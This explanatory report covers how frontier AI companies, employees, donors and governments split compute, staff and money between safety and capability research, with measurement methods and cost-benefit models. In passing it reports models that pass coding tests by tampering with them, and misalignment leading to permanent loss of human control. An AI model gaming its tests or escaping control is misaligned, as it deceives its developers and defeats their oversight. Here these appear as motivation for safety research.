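# How AI companies, their staff and donors decide how much to give safety research

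## Who decides, and what there is to divide

The companies that build the most capable AI models, often called frontier AI companies, include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. They develop stronger models, run existing models for customers, and research how to make models safe. All three kinds of work draw on the same money, staff and computer chips, so in the short run a company can usually give safety research more only by giving something else less. Executives, employees, donors and governments now all try to influence how these resources are divided.

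The dispute stems from a worry about what very capable models might do. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes misalignment as the risk that a system's goals or behaviour diverge from what its developers intended, perhaps in ways that stay hidden until the system has more autonomy. The worry grows as AI systems do more of the work of designing their successors, because each generation might then arrive before people understand the last one.

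### Safety research and capability research

Safety research is work meant to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. In alignment research, its best-known branch, researchers try to make a model pursue the goals its developers intend. Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a model to work out why it behaves as it does. Other teams build monitoring systems, which use software and human review to catch harmful actions while a model is in use. Others test models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network.

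Capability research aims to make AI models more capable, including by training new models and testing better methods. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), an economics paper, considers these two activities alongside serving customers, which engineers call inference. During inference, a finished model answers questions, writes code and does other paid work.

Both definitions depend on the purpose of the work, and much of it has two purposes. For example, some models learn to write software by trial and error, earning a reward whenever their program passes a set of tests. Some of them learn to pass by tampering with the tests. A researcher who closes that loophole removes a form of cheating that would be dangerous in a more powerful system. The fix also makes the model better at programming, because the training now rewards code that works.

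Oversight is another example. People cannot check every line of a long piece of AI work, so researchers train a separate model to point out likely errors to a human supervisor. That helps people stay in control. But researchers can also use the reviewing model's assessments to train the next model, which then makes fewer mistakes and is therefore more capable.

Safety research can also make models more capable, an effect called spillover. Spillover gives companies a commercial reason to fund the research, since it improves their products. But it also speeds up the development of stronger models and any dangers they bring, so the net effect on safety can be smaller than the researchers intended.

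Spillover also complicates the counting, because someone has to decide how to classify mixed work. Anthropic used a stricter rule when it estimated that about 6 percent of its research computing went to safety in a sample week. If work advanced safety and capability equally, it was counted as capability work, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Under the opposite rule, a company could raise its safety figure by relabelling projects, without moving any chips or researchers.

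### Money, staff time and compute

Money is the most flexible of the three resources over several years because it can buy the other two. Staff time is harder to reassign, since a specialist in training very large models can't quickly become an interpretability researcher, and the companies compete for a small pool of experienced people.

Compute is the processing capacity of AI chips, usually counted in chip-hours (one chip running for one hour). In company accounts, the word often has a broader meaning. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* includes data centres and power as well as chips, and reports that compute in this sense was Anthropic's biggest expense, at $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026.

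Of the three resources, compute causes the most argument, largely because the same chips can do any of the work. In the prospectus it filed in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" (quoted in Gan), meaning that the chips are interchangeable. The company divides this pool among research, model development, customers and its own internal use, so a chip running a safety experiment can't train the next model or serve a paying customer at the same time.

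The interchangeability has limits. Anthropic runs several makes of chip, and it warns investors that if its needs change, its leased or dedicated infrastructure could suit them poorly. Large training runs also need many chips wired closely together, whereas plenty of safety experiments can run on a modest number. These limits make it harder to move chips between uses, but they do not give safety research a supply of its own.

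A shortage of compute makes the conflict worse. Anthropic told investors that customers want more compute than it has, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The article also reports that in the first half of 2026 the company took in $16.3 billion in revenue and spent about $2.4 billion on serving customers, so it earned almost seven dollars for each dollar of serving cost. That ratio gives a rough idea of the revenue lost by diverting chips, though it is an average and the next customer might pay less. Still, the chips a safety team asks for have an obvious and lucrative alternative use.

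A company cannot solve a shortage of compute just by spending more. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic held more than $131 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to figures the blogger thezvi collected in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, but it was still short of compute. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* explains that companies must book much of their capacity years in advance, before they know how much of it customers will use. This year's supply therefore reflects decisions executives made some time ago, and the main decision left within the year is how to split it.

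Capability researchers have good reason to want as much compute as they can get. OpenAI's early analysis *AI and compute* named three drivers of progress, which were better algorithms, data and compute, and noted that more compute seemed to lead predictably to better performance. Compute is also much easier to measure than the other two, which helps explain why so many proposals about safety research are stated as a percentage of it.

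The share of compute that a company gives to safety research can be a misleading measure of its effort. Safety research usually needs less compute than training very large models, a caveat that Anthropic attached to its own figures, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). A company that gives safety a small share of its chips may give it a larger share of its researchers, and a safety team may lack people or good ideas more than hardware. The distinction between people and chips is also becoming less clear. The Business Times reported that about 30,000 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, were doing research and engineering work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. Agents run on chips, so as they do more of the research, deciding who works on safety becomes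 partly a decision about compute.

The safety share is the part of a company's compute, staff or money that goes to safety research, and it means little without a stated total. Gan gives an example that assumes a company uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. Safety then gets 5 percent of all compute but about 9 percent of research compute, which excludes customer use, and the company could correctly publish either figure.

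On the same split, doubling safety research from 5 to 10 percent of all compute means taking five percentage points from other uses. If they come from the compute that serves customers, customers get less service now and the company loses revenue. If they come from capability research, the next models arrive later, and so do any benefits to customers.

A share of compute also differs from a fixed amount. If total compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, a constant 5 percent share provides twice as much compute after six months, while a fixed number of chip-hours per month falls to half its former share. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent was a fixed amount, because it referred to the compute the company had secured by that date.

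### Who has a say, and through what lever

Executives and research leads have the most direct control. They assign chips and people to teams, approve large training runs and decide which projects wait. They can also reallocate existing compute or staff from other work to safety research, which can take effect far sooner than an order for new chips. Outsiders see little of this. Tom's Hardware noted that Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split among training, research and customers.

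Executives often reply that competition leaves them no choice. Nolan cites experts who hold that no company can credibly slow down alone, because it would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. The same reasoning applies to moving chips out of capability research. This is a serious argument, but it does not show that a company has no choice at all. Anthropic states in its prospectus that it has delayed releases so that safety measures could keep pace, and it accepted that disadvantage without waiting for its competitors.

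Boards and shareholders have less direct control. A board can appoint or dismiss the chief executive, approve a budget or forbid a project, and shareholders ordinarily elect the board. Neither allocates chips week by week, but they can set limits on those who do. Their power to set those limits depends on the company's legal form. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Ordinary investors there have little influence. Under the plan described in Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings*, the seven co-founders together direct a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on key matters. A separate trust with no financial stake in the company elects the majority of the board, thezvi explains. An investor who wanted a larger share of resources to go to safety would have to persuade the founders or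 the trust.

Employees cannot order a reallocation, but the companies need them, and they can choose where to work, which projects to join and what to sign. Nolan reported that more than 1,200 staff of the leading companies signed a statement in July 2026 asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development. Others resign publicly. That September, an Anthropic employee published a resignation post accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Ghaffary links the post to a surge of public anxiety about AI in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Signing a statement requires less sacrifice than resigning, so it is weaker evidence of how much a person would give up.

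Pay affects how much an employee gives up by leaving. Equity means shares, or rights to shares, that employees receive as part of their pay. Vesting is the schedule on which they come to own that equity. Someone promised 4,000 shares over four years might gain 1,000 a year, and would forfeit 2,000 by leaving after two. Staff with equity have a stake in the company's commercial success, and vesting gives them a reason to stay even when they disagree with its choices.

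Donors, who include wealthy individuals, foundations and some of the companies' own staff, mainly fund work outside the companies by nonprofit research groups, university laboratories and independent testers. Their money can hire researchers and rent computing time, but it gives donors no claim on a company's internal chips and usually no access to its unreleased models.

Two arrangements matter for employees who give. A donor-advised fund is a charitable account that gives the donor a tax deduction immediately and lets them recommend grants later. An employee can therefore put in shares during a high-income year and take longer to choose recipients. A donation match is an employer's promise to add a set amount to what an employee gives. With a one-to-one match, a $10,000 gift brings the charity $20,000.

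Only governments can set rules that bind every company in their reach. They can require tests, demand information or hold back a model. In 2026 Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, Nolan reported. But rules about releases mostly don't affect how companies divide their compute. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, six AI and chip companies committed to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models, but Gan points out that the accord contains no figure for safety compute.

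Some proposals would go further and have governments influence how companies divide resources internally. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest that governments first define the point at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. Past that point, governments would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. Fist and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of such pacing outweigh the downsides, and worry that governments might carry it out badly. Officials would also need to tell safety research from capability research, which is hard in mixed cases even for the people doing the work.

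### The questions, in order

Anyone who has a say over the safety share, from a chief executive to an employee with shares to give away, meets roughly these questions in turn:

1. How much does safety research get now, and of which total?
2. How much would be enough, given what extra chips or researchers could achieve?
3. What do the people who work at these companies think, and do the ones who speak up resemble the ones who stay quiet?
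4. How far do equity and career prospects shape those views?
5. If safety research should get more compute and staff, which other work gives them up, and who hands them out?
6. What can donors usefully pay for outside the company's budget?
7. Once a company has promised a share, what makes the promise hold when customers are waiting or a rival pulls ahead?

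## Measuring how much safety research gets now

Outsiders use compute, staff, publications and job postings to estimate how much AI companies give to safety research. Compute figures have to come from the company, because nobody outside can see how it uses its chips. Anyone can count the other three from public information, though the counts are often poor. The percentages people quote range from about 3% to 12%, and much of the difference comes from what they counted and which total they divided by.

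### Compute

Anthropic published its compute figures on 17 September 2026, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading companies to slow down together. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents, and how Anthropic divides its compute. According to Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, the company included compute because the way a developer divides it shows where the developer is putting its effort and how that changes over time. Compute is also "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, so it could matter a great deal if companies ever agree to limits that others have to check.

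Anthropic reported that safety work used 6 percent of its research compute in a single week, 13 to 20 July 2026. Soni reported for Reuters that safety's share was about 12 percent for research carried out by AI itself. Infobae lists alignment, interpretability and evaluation tests as examples of what counted as safety work.

The two percentages are shares of different totals. The 12 percent is safety's share of the compute Anthropic used for research driven by AI agents. People still take part in this research. The top level of Anthropic's automation scale is full autonomy, and Claude, the company's AI model, has not reached it in any area the company measured.

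Together, the percentages also limit how much research compute the agents can be using, assuming their work is part of the same research total. If the agents used well over half of that total, their safety projects alone would take more than 6 percent of research compute. If they used a quarter, their safety projects would account for 3 of the 6 percentage points, and safety would get only 4 percent of the compute in the rest of the research. Anthropic also found that Claude led 26 percent of its research work in August, but that figure measures work rather than compute, so it doesn't show what share of the compute the agents used.

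Some outlets misreported the 12 percent. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* said that AI-driven research made up 12 percent of research compute, which would measure automation rather than safety research. Ghaffary wrote that between 6 and 12 percent of the company's computing resources went to safety monitoring, but the figures are shares of research compute, and they cover safety research, of which monitoring is one branch. Soni's reading, which matches those in Infobae and in Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, is the one to use.

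Neither percentage is a share of all Anthropic's compute, but the company's accounts allow a rough conversion. Serving customers accounted for about 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, according to figures reported by Hindustan Times and Tom's Hardware. If serving customers also used about 27 percent of the chips, and research used the rest, then 6 percent of research compute would be a little over 4 percent of the total. This is only a guess, because the spending figures cover six months and the safety figure covers one week.

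Anthropic describes its estimates as conservative because it counts work that serves safety and capability equally as capability work. Splitting that work evenly between the two would raise the safety figure above 6 percent, and counting all of it as safety would raise it further. The size of the increase depends on how much evenly mixed work there was, which can't be worked out from the 6 percent figure. The rule is less strict than it may sound, because work that leans towards safety presumably counts as safety research in full, even if it also makes models more capable.

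Some researchers want a stricter line between safety and capability research. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would count compute as capability research if the work improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, explain the reasoning behind this kind of rule. They want a definition that still works when companies relabel projects to get around it, so they would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss real capability research. They note that the simplest robust definition would treat everything an AI company does as a capability activity, but they prefer a narrower one, partly because companies could then use their remaining compute to improve safety.

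These stricter definitions are meant for limiting capability research. They are a poor guide to how much safety research a company does, because work that isn't capability research isn't necessarily safety research. Westover and Sheffield would leave narrow product development out of the capability total, so a company could report a large share of non-capability work while doing very little on safety.

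Dean and Larsen propose a way for a company to calculate what percentage of its computing power goes to safety research. The company would log every job with the chip-hours used, the type of chip, the time, and the person or agent who started it. It would then convert usage of different chips into a common unit, such as the equivalent of one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. After that, staff and AI classifiers would sort the jobs into categories, and the company would estimate how much of its hardware sat idle.

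An hour on an old chip does less work than an hour on a new one, so a company whose safety teams mainly used old chips could make their share look bigger by adding up raw hours instead of converting them. Dean and Larsen therefore want companies to publish their conversion ratios, describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen non-capability projects, and let outside auditors check the account.

A week is also a short sample. If a large training run started that week, safety's share would fall even if no safety team lost any compute. The July week came before the reallocations of late 2026, so it is more useful as a baseline than as a current figure. Anthropic plans to publish its measures regularly, which would help with both problems. Comparing companies will be harder. According to Business Today, Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no standard method and that using AI systems to evaluate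 AI-generated work is risky.

### One company, several percentages

An invented company shows how much the choice of total and category can matter. It uses 40 percent of its compute to serve customers, 50 percent for capability research and 4 percent for safety research. Another 3 percent runs safeguards on its products, such as classifiers that look for attempts at misuse, and the last 3 percent sits idle. The company could publish any of these figures without stating anything false:

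| Counted as safety research | Total | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research (4) | All compute (100) | 4% |
| Safety research (4) | Compute in use (97) | 4.1% |
| Safety research (4) | Research compute (54) | 7.4% |
| Safety research and safeguards (7) | Research compute and safeguards (57) | 12.3% |

The last figure is three times the first, though both describe the same chips. Leaving out idle hardware makes little difference here. Excluding customer use from the total nearly doubles the share that goes to safety, and counting the safeguards as safety work raises it by about another two-thirds.

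People can reasonably disagree about whether to count safeguards as safety research. Safeguards reduce harm from models already in use, and a company may well have spent years researching them. But researchers learn little about how to make the next model safe from running a classifier on customers' messages, and the compute required depends mostly on the number of customers. Dean and Larsen put safeguard classifiers in a separate category, so readers can decide whether to include them in the total.

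How a company classifies mixed work can change the result just as much. Suppose that 3 of the 50 points of capability research serve safety and capability equally. Anthropic's rule would count them as capability research. If the company counted them as safety research instead, the safety share of research compute would rise from 7.4 to 13 percent without any change in the research itself.

Safety's share of research can also rise when safety research gets no extra compute. If the same company moves 25 percentage points of its compute from capability research to serving customers, safety research still has 4 percent of all compute. But total research falls from 54 points to 29, so safety's share of research rises to 13.8 percent. Someone who worries about the pace of AI development might welcome that change because capability research has halved, but it wouldn't produce any more alignment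 experiments.

### Staff

The most quoted headcount comes from Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a column for Bloomberg Opinion. Glass.ai, a data company, scraped public web pages to find out who works at four AI companies and what they do. It found 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees, or at most 3.4 percent. About 200 of the safety staff worked at OpenAI, and two or three worked at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Olson called the result a rough estimate, but thought it showed a disturbing imbalance between safety roles and the money going into more powerful systems.

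A count like this can be too low or too high. It can miss safety researchers because many researchers at AI companies have the job title "member of technical staff", which doesn't show whether they study alignment or train larger models. Some people's online profiles are also out of date or never mention their projects. The count can also include people who don't do safety research, such as someone with "safety" in their title who writes usage policies or reviews reports of abuse.

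The companies replied, with some justification, that safety work is spread across many teams, so a count of dedicated staff misses much of it. For example, a scraper would miss the contribution of an engineer on a training team who improves safety by fixing a reward loophole. Alibaba Cloud, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, divides its safety work between the team that builds the models and a separate security team. But the companies' reply could be used to defend almost any number, because it doesn't include how much time people on other teams spend on safety. A company could provide this by counting full-time equivalents, so that two people who each spend half their week on safety research count as one. It would still have to decide whether work like the loophole fix counts as safety research, which is the same classification problem that affects the compute figures.

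The 3.4 percent and Anthropic's 6 percent aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that safety gets a larger share of compute than of staff. Glass.ai's total includes salespeople, lawyers and recruiters, while Anthropic's total leaves out the compute that serves customers. If a quarter of the 11,000 employees were researchers, and all 373 safety staff were among them, safety would have about 14 percent of the researchers. The true proportion of researchers may be quite different, but any comparison needs some adjustment of this kind. The two figures also cover different groups of companies.

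Asking the companies would remove some of the guesswork. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on safety. The nonprofit publishes it twice a year, and for the July edition it also sent out a survey that included nine questions on safety practices, frameworks and teams. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told AFP that it had contacted Mistral "many, many times".

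The four companies that did not answer the survey also took the bottom four places in the ranking, partly because taking part is one of the 37 indicators that the reviewers consider. But companies with few safety staff also have less reason to answer questions about them. If that keeps some from replying, an average based on the companies that did reply would overstate the industry's safety staffing, an error known as non-response bias.

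When a company doesn't answer, outsiders have to rely on public evidence. The index reports no sign of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which fits Glass.ai's figure of two or three people. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both findings depend on what xAI makes public and could miss staff it doesn't advertise. Still, a large safety team would normally leave some trace in papers, talks or job advertisements.

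Seven outside experts graded the companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Technical safety research was one of four indicators in the existential safety category, which covers protection against the most extreme risks. No company got better than a D+ in that category. The grades can't be turned into numbers of researchers, because a low grade could reflect either a small effort or a large one that the reviewers thought was unlikely to work.

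### Publications

Research papers and blog posts are public, so they are easy to count. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publication index. The OpenAI posts go back to 2016 and the Anthropic posts to 2021, while DeepMind's index starts in 2023.

Finke had Gemini, Google's language model, estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else, and then rounded the safety probability to a yes or a no. Rounding obscures mixed cases, because a title rated 45 percent likely to be about safety counts as zero, and one rated 55 percent counts as a whole safety publication. Finke then fitted a regression for each company that lets the share of safety work change gradually over time, which gives a trend with a band of uncertainty rather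 than a single percentage.

OpenAI's safety share was rising, DeepMind's was rising slightly, and Anthropic's was falling. Finke called Anthropic's downward trend very robust. It was surprising because many people in the field regard Anthropic as the company that cares most about safety. Finke concluded that this reputation came mostly from Anthropic's output around 2023, and that someone judging only by current publications might rank Anthropic and OpenAI equally.

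The evidence does not support that conclusion very well. One commenter pointed out that Anthropic puts many of its safety posts only on a separate alignment blog, which Finke had not included, and Finke accepted that the analysis would need a second version. Even without this error, the fall might reflect a change in what the company chose to publicise. Finke suggested that the people behind products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, may have become more vocal. The numbers are also small. OpenAI's 59 posts over about a decade come to roughly six a year, so two or three extra posts could change a year's share a lot. The uncertainty bands for the companies overlapped or nearly did.

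Another commenter argued that counting publications overstates safety's share of research, a problem that a better scraper could not fix. Leading companies rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, because competitors would use it, but they are often more willing to publish safety research. Finke replied that successful results should come out after about six months, but the commenter thought most do not.

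At DeepMind, another bias works in the opposite direction. The company publishes a lot of scientific research that has little to do with its Gemini models, which enlarges the total and may make safety look like a smaller part of its work on advanced AI than it is. Finke also knew safety researchers there who reported more difficulty getting resources or permission to publish. If permission is the obstacle, the count misses some finished safety research.

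Publication counts also don't measure effort, because a short blog post by one person counts the same as a paper that took twenty people a year. Finke suggested weighting papers by the number of authors, which would help somewhat. Publication counts are probably most useful for following one company over time, if its publishing habits stay the same. Anthropic's separate blog shows how easily those habits can change.

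### Job postings

Job postings give some indication of where a company wants to grow. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (2026), Denain and Hutcheson, of the research group Epoch AI, studied the open roles at leading AI companies in early March 2026. Research of all kinds made up 12 percent of open roles at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI. Sales and related work was the largest category at both, and over the previous year it had grown from 17 to 31 percent of Anthropic's openings and from 18 to 28 percent of OpenAI's.

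The analysis gives no separate figure for safety. If every safety researcher's job were listed under research, safety's share of the openings would be at most 12 and 7 percent, and the actual shares would be well below those limits because most AI companies are also hiring for capability research. But some safety jobs may be listed under engineering or policy, so the limits are uncertain.

The percentages are also based on fairly small numbers. OpenAI had 21 openings connected with its own chips, which Denain and Hutcheson put at 3 percent of its listings. That implies about 700 listings in all, and around 50 in research. Five new listings for alignment researchers would be a noticeable change in a pool of that size, although Denain and Hutcheson warn that one listing can lead to ten hires or to none. Openings are also a poor guide to existing staff, because a team with many vacancies might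 be large and growing, or might not exist yet.

The postings do show that sales roles, including jobs helping customers adopt AI, made up a growing share of both companies' hiring. This affects how to read later headcounts. If a company doubles its workforce and most of the new people work in sales, safety's share of all staff will probably fall, even if the safety team grows. Safety's share of researchers could rise at the same time, so a critic and the company could cite opposite trends and both be right.

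### Reading a published share

Someone who comes across a new figure for safety research can test it with these questions:

- What is the total? A share of all compute, research compute, employees, researchers or open roles can each give a different answer for the same company.
- What did the company include? Safeguards on products, policy staff and general product work can all make the figure larger.
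- Where did it put work that serves both safety and capability? A rule that sends ties to capability gives a lower figure than one that splits them.
- How long a period does the figure cover, and was anything unusual going on, such as a large training run?
- How big is the amount behind the percentage? A stable share of a fast-growing total is a growing effort, and a rising share of a shrinking research budget may not be.
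- Who did the counting, and could anyone outside the company check it?
- What is missing, and would it push the share up or down? Secret capability research makes safety's share of publications too high. Vague job titles make its share of staff too low.
- Did the company use the same method last time? If not, an apparent trend may only reflect the new method.
- Does the news report match the original? Where reports disagree, as they did over Anthropic's 12 percent, look for the exact total in the company's own wording.

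## Working out how much would be enough

Whether the current safety share is too small depends on how much danger advanced AI poses and how much of that danger more research would remove. Researchers have proposed spending a fixed share of research budgets on safety, compared costs and benefits for a whole country, and modelled how a single company could divide its chips. Their answers differ widely, mostly because they start from different assumptions about the danger and how well research reduces it.

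### One third of the research budget

Bengio, Hinton and 23 colleagues made the best-known proposal in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), which the journal Science published in 2024. They called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use, a share they described as comparable to what the same organisations spend on capabilities.

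The paper gives good reasons to spend more on safety research. Only an estimated 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety, and researchers had done comparatively little work on many of the open problems, so further work might well make progress. Bengio and colleagues also argue that companies can't solve these problems just by training bigger models with more compute, which is how they have improved capabilities.

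But none of these reasons explains why the figure should be a third rather than a fifth or a half. In support of it, Bengio and colleagues cite *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which lists research problems but doesn't estimate the cost of solving them. They also acknowledge that nobody knows whether technical work can solve the problems in time. The figure is a judgement by well-informed people about how much effort is needed. It deserves some weight, but it can't show that a company spending 30 percent is doing too little or that one spending 35 percent is doing enough.

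The proposal also defines safety research more broadly than this report has so far. It includes work to reduce bias, build in the values of the many groups AI will affect, and defend society against misuse. A company could therefore reach a third with much less alignment research than the figure suggests, so comparing the third with Anthropic's 6 percent exaggerates the gap.

The proposal concerns budgets, but applying it to compute shows how loose it is. Two companies with equal compute could both start from Gan's example split of 50 percent for capability research, 5 for safety research and 45 for customers. If the first keeps 45 percent for customers, it needs to give safety research about 18 percent of all compute to make it a third of the research total. If the second keeps 50 percent for capability research, it needs to give safety research 25 percent, which leaves 25 for customers.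 Both would meet the target, but the second would use over a third more compute for safety research than the first.

A fixed share is easy to state and fairly easy to compare with a company's accounts, which helps explain the appeal of OpenAI's 20 percent pledge. But it stays the same whether the next project would prevent a disaster or repeat last year's work. To account for that difference, funders have to estimate what the next dollar would achieve.

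### Costs and benefits for a whole country

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) approaches the risk that AI kills everyone as an economist would approach road safety. Under this approach, spending should rise until another dollar buys only a dollar's worth of risk reduction, because beyond that point people would gain more by using the money for something else.

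To apply the rule, Jones needs a price for risk. US government agencies use a value of about $10 million per statistical life when they assess safety policies. This isn't the price at which anyone would agree to die. It reflects what people will pay to reduce small risks. If 100 people each face a 1 percent risk of death, removing the risk saves one life on average. At $10 million per life, that is worth $100,000 to each of them:

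1% × $10,000,000 = $100,000

This is more than a year's US economic output per person, about $85,000. Spread over 20 years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or roughly 6 percent of output. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. The comparison makes the amounts look less strange, but Jones concedes there is little to suggest that 4 percent was the right amount.

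The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, and research might remove only part of it. Jones's main calculation therefore adds assumptions about effectiveness:

- There is a 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone, and the danger comes after ten years.
- Research can eliminate at most half of that risk.
- Spending a full year's GDP on research would remove half of the part that research can eliminate.
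- The welfare of future generations counts for nothing.

On these assumptions, Jones finds that the country should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. In 10 million simulations that Jones ran with different inputs, the best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year. It was at least 1 percent in about two thirds of the simulations and zero in the other third, where the risk was very small or research did little to reduce it.

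These results look too high given their inputs. By Jones's calculation, people would pay about 60 percent of one year's GDP to eliminate all the risk that research can remove. Yet spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 158 percent of one year's GDP and removes only two thirds of that risk. The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 draft. The equation treats ten years of spending as one year's, but values a life in single years of consumption. With the units matched and the other inputs unchanged, the first dollar buys only about 42 cents' worth of risk reduction, so the right amount to spend at a 1 percent risk would be zero. In the abstract of the published version, Jones repeats that spending at least 1 percent of GDP is justified in most scenarios.

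The case for large spending still holds if the danger is greater. Jones cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the existential risk at 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. At 5 percent, the corrected calculation gives about $2.10 of benefit for the first dollar, and the best amount to spend is about 8 percent of GDP a year. The break-even risk is about 2.4 percent, or about 0.8 percent if people give modest weight to future generations, which Jones represents by tripling the value of survival. The rule is sound, but its answer can range from nothing to 8 percent of GDP within the range of risks that experts take seriously. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't name the exact right number.

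In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner estimate that society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid existential risk, even if the risk is as low as the least worried experts believe. But their estimate assumes that the spending would remove the risk completely, so it is the most that certainty would be worth and doesn't show how much safety the money would buy. They conclude that underinvestment is "colossal" partly by comparing the 10 percent with the 1 to 3 percent of AI publications that concern safety, but a share of papers can't be compared with a share of national consumption.

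### What the money could buy

One objection to all these sums is that safety researchers couldn't spend that much. One percent of US GDP is about $290 billion a year. At $1 million per researcher, including computing costs, that would pay for 290,000 people. Glass.ai found 373 safety staff at four leading companies. Most of the money would have to go to people with no experience in the field, or to projects that nobody currently thinks are worth doing.

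In Jones's model, this objection amounts to assuming that safety spending is less effective. If spending a year's GDP removed 20 percent of the removable risk instead of 50 percent, then at a 5 percent risk the first dollar would buy about 68 cents' worth of safety instead of $2.10. The best amount to spend would again be zero. Uncertainty about what research can achieve therefore matters as much as uncertainty about the danger, though it gets much less attention.

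A company or donor has an easier decision because it isn't choosing how to spend a share of GDP. If removing a 1 percent risk is worth $100,000 to each of 340 million Americans, it is worth about $34 trillion in total. A $1 billion research programme would then pay for itself if it removed one part in 34,000 of that risk. Jones's formula implies that it would remove only about one part in 80,000, but it also implies that the first billion dollars achieves hardly more than the thousandth billion. That is implausible for a field this small, where a funder can start with the most promising projects. So even someone who rejects spending whole percentage points of GDP could consistently support several times the current budget.

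A shortage of researchers limits how fast a programme can grow more than how large it can eventually become. New people need supervision, and a team of 50 can't train 500 recruits in a few months. It could perhaps double each year, reaching 400 after three years. AI agents may ease this limit by letting each person run more experiments, but somebody still has to choose the experiments and check the results. A company that expects to need a large safety programme in three years therefore has reason to start hiring now, even if the extra staff achieve less at first.

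### Dividing one company's compute

Gan's model starts from the 50-5-45 split and follows a company through a "takeoff period". The period begins when AI can automate AI engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed the period lasts 18 months, and the company's compute doubles every six months. The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI.

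Gan measures the danger as a hazard, the chance of catastrophe per month if none has happened yet. Adding up the hazard over the period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). If that probability is 75 percent, H is about 1.39. Halving H lowers the probability to 50 percent rather than 37.5 percent, because at high levels of danger a company that avoids one disaster may still have another.

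Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the hazard from then on. A year of it at the 5 percent share cuts the later hazard to about 36 percent of what it would have been. More compute speeds up the learning, but with diminishing returns:

learning speed = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

The first half represents what the company learns without dedicated compute, for example by studying models already in use. Under this formula, doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about 20 percent, and quadrupling it to 20 percent speeds up learning by 50 percent. The 18 percent share that would satisfy the one-third proposal speeds up learning by about 46 percent.

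Extra compute for safety has to come from customers or from capability research. Only taking it from capability research delays later models, which gives safety researchers more time before the most dangerous models exist. In Gan's main scenario, a unit of compute taken from capability research therefore removes 25 percent more hazard than a unit taken from customers.

Delay also does harm, and how much depends on whether the chips can serve customers once the takeoff period ends and capability research no longer needs them. If they can do so at once, each month of delay keeps a lot of service from customers, and taking the safety compute from customers in the first place does less harm. If they can't, perhaps because the company built its data centres for training, delay does little harm and capability research should give up compute too. In the main scenario, the dividing line is whether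 customers could use 63.5 percent of all compute after the takeoff.

Where to take extra safety compute from also depends on the current split. When capability research already has more than about 64 percent of compute, losing one percentage point barely slows it, so it is the better source whatever happens to the chips later. Paying customers account for only about 27 percent of Anthropic's compute spending, so Gan concludes that the company should take the extra compute from capability research. That is plausible, but the other 73 percent includes free users and the company's internal use, so the true research share could be below 64 percent.

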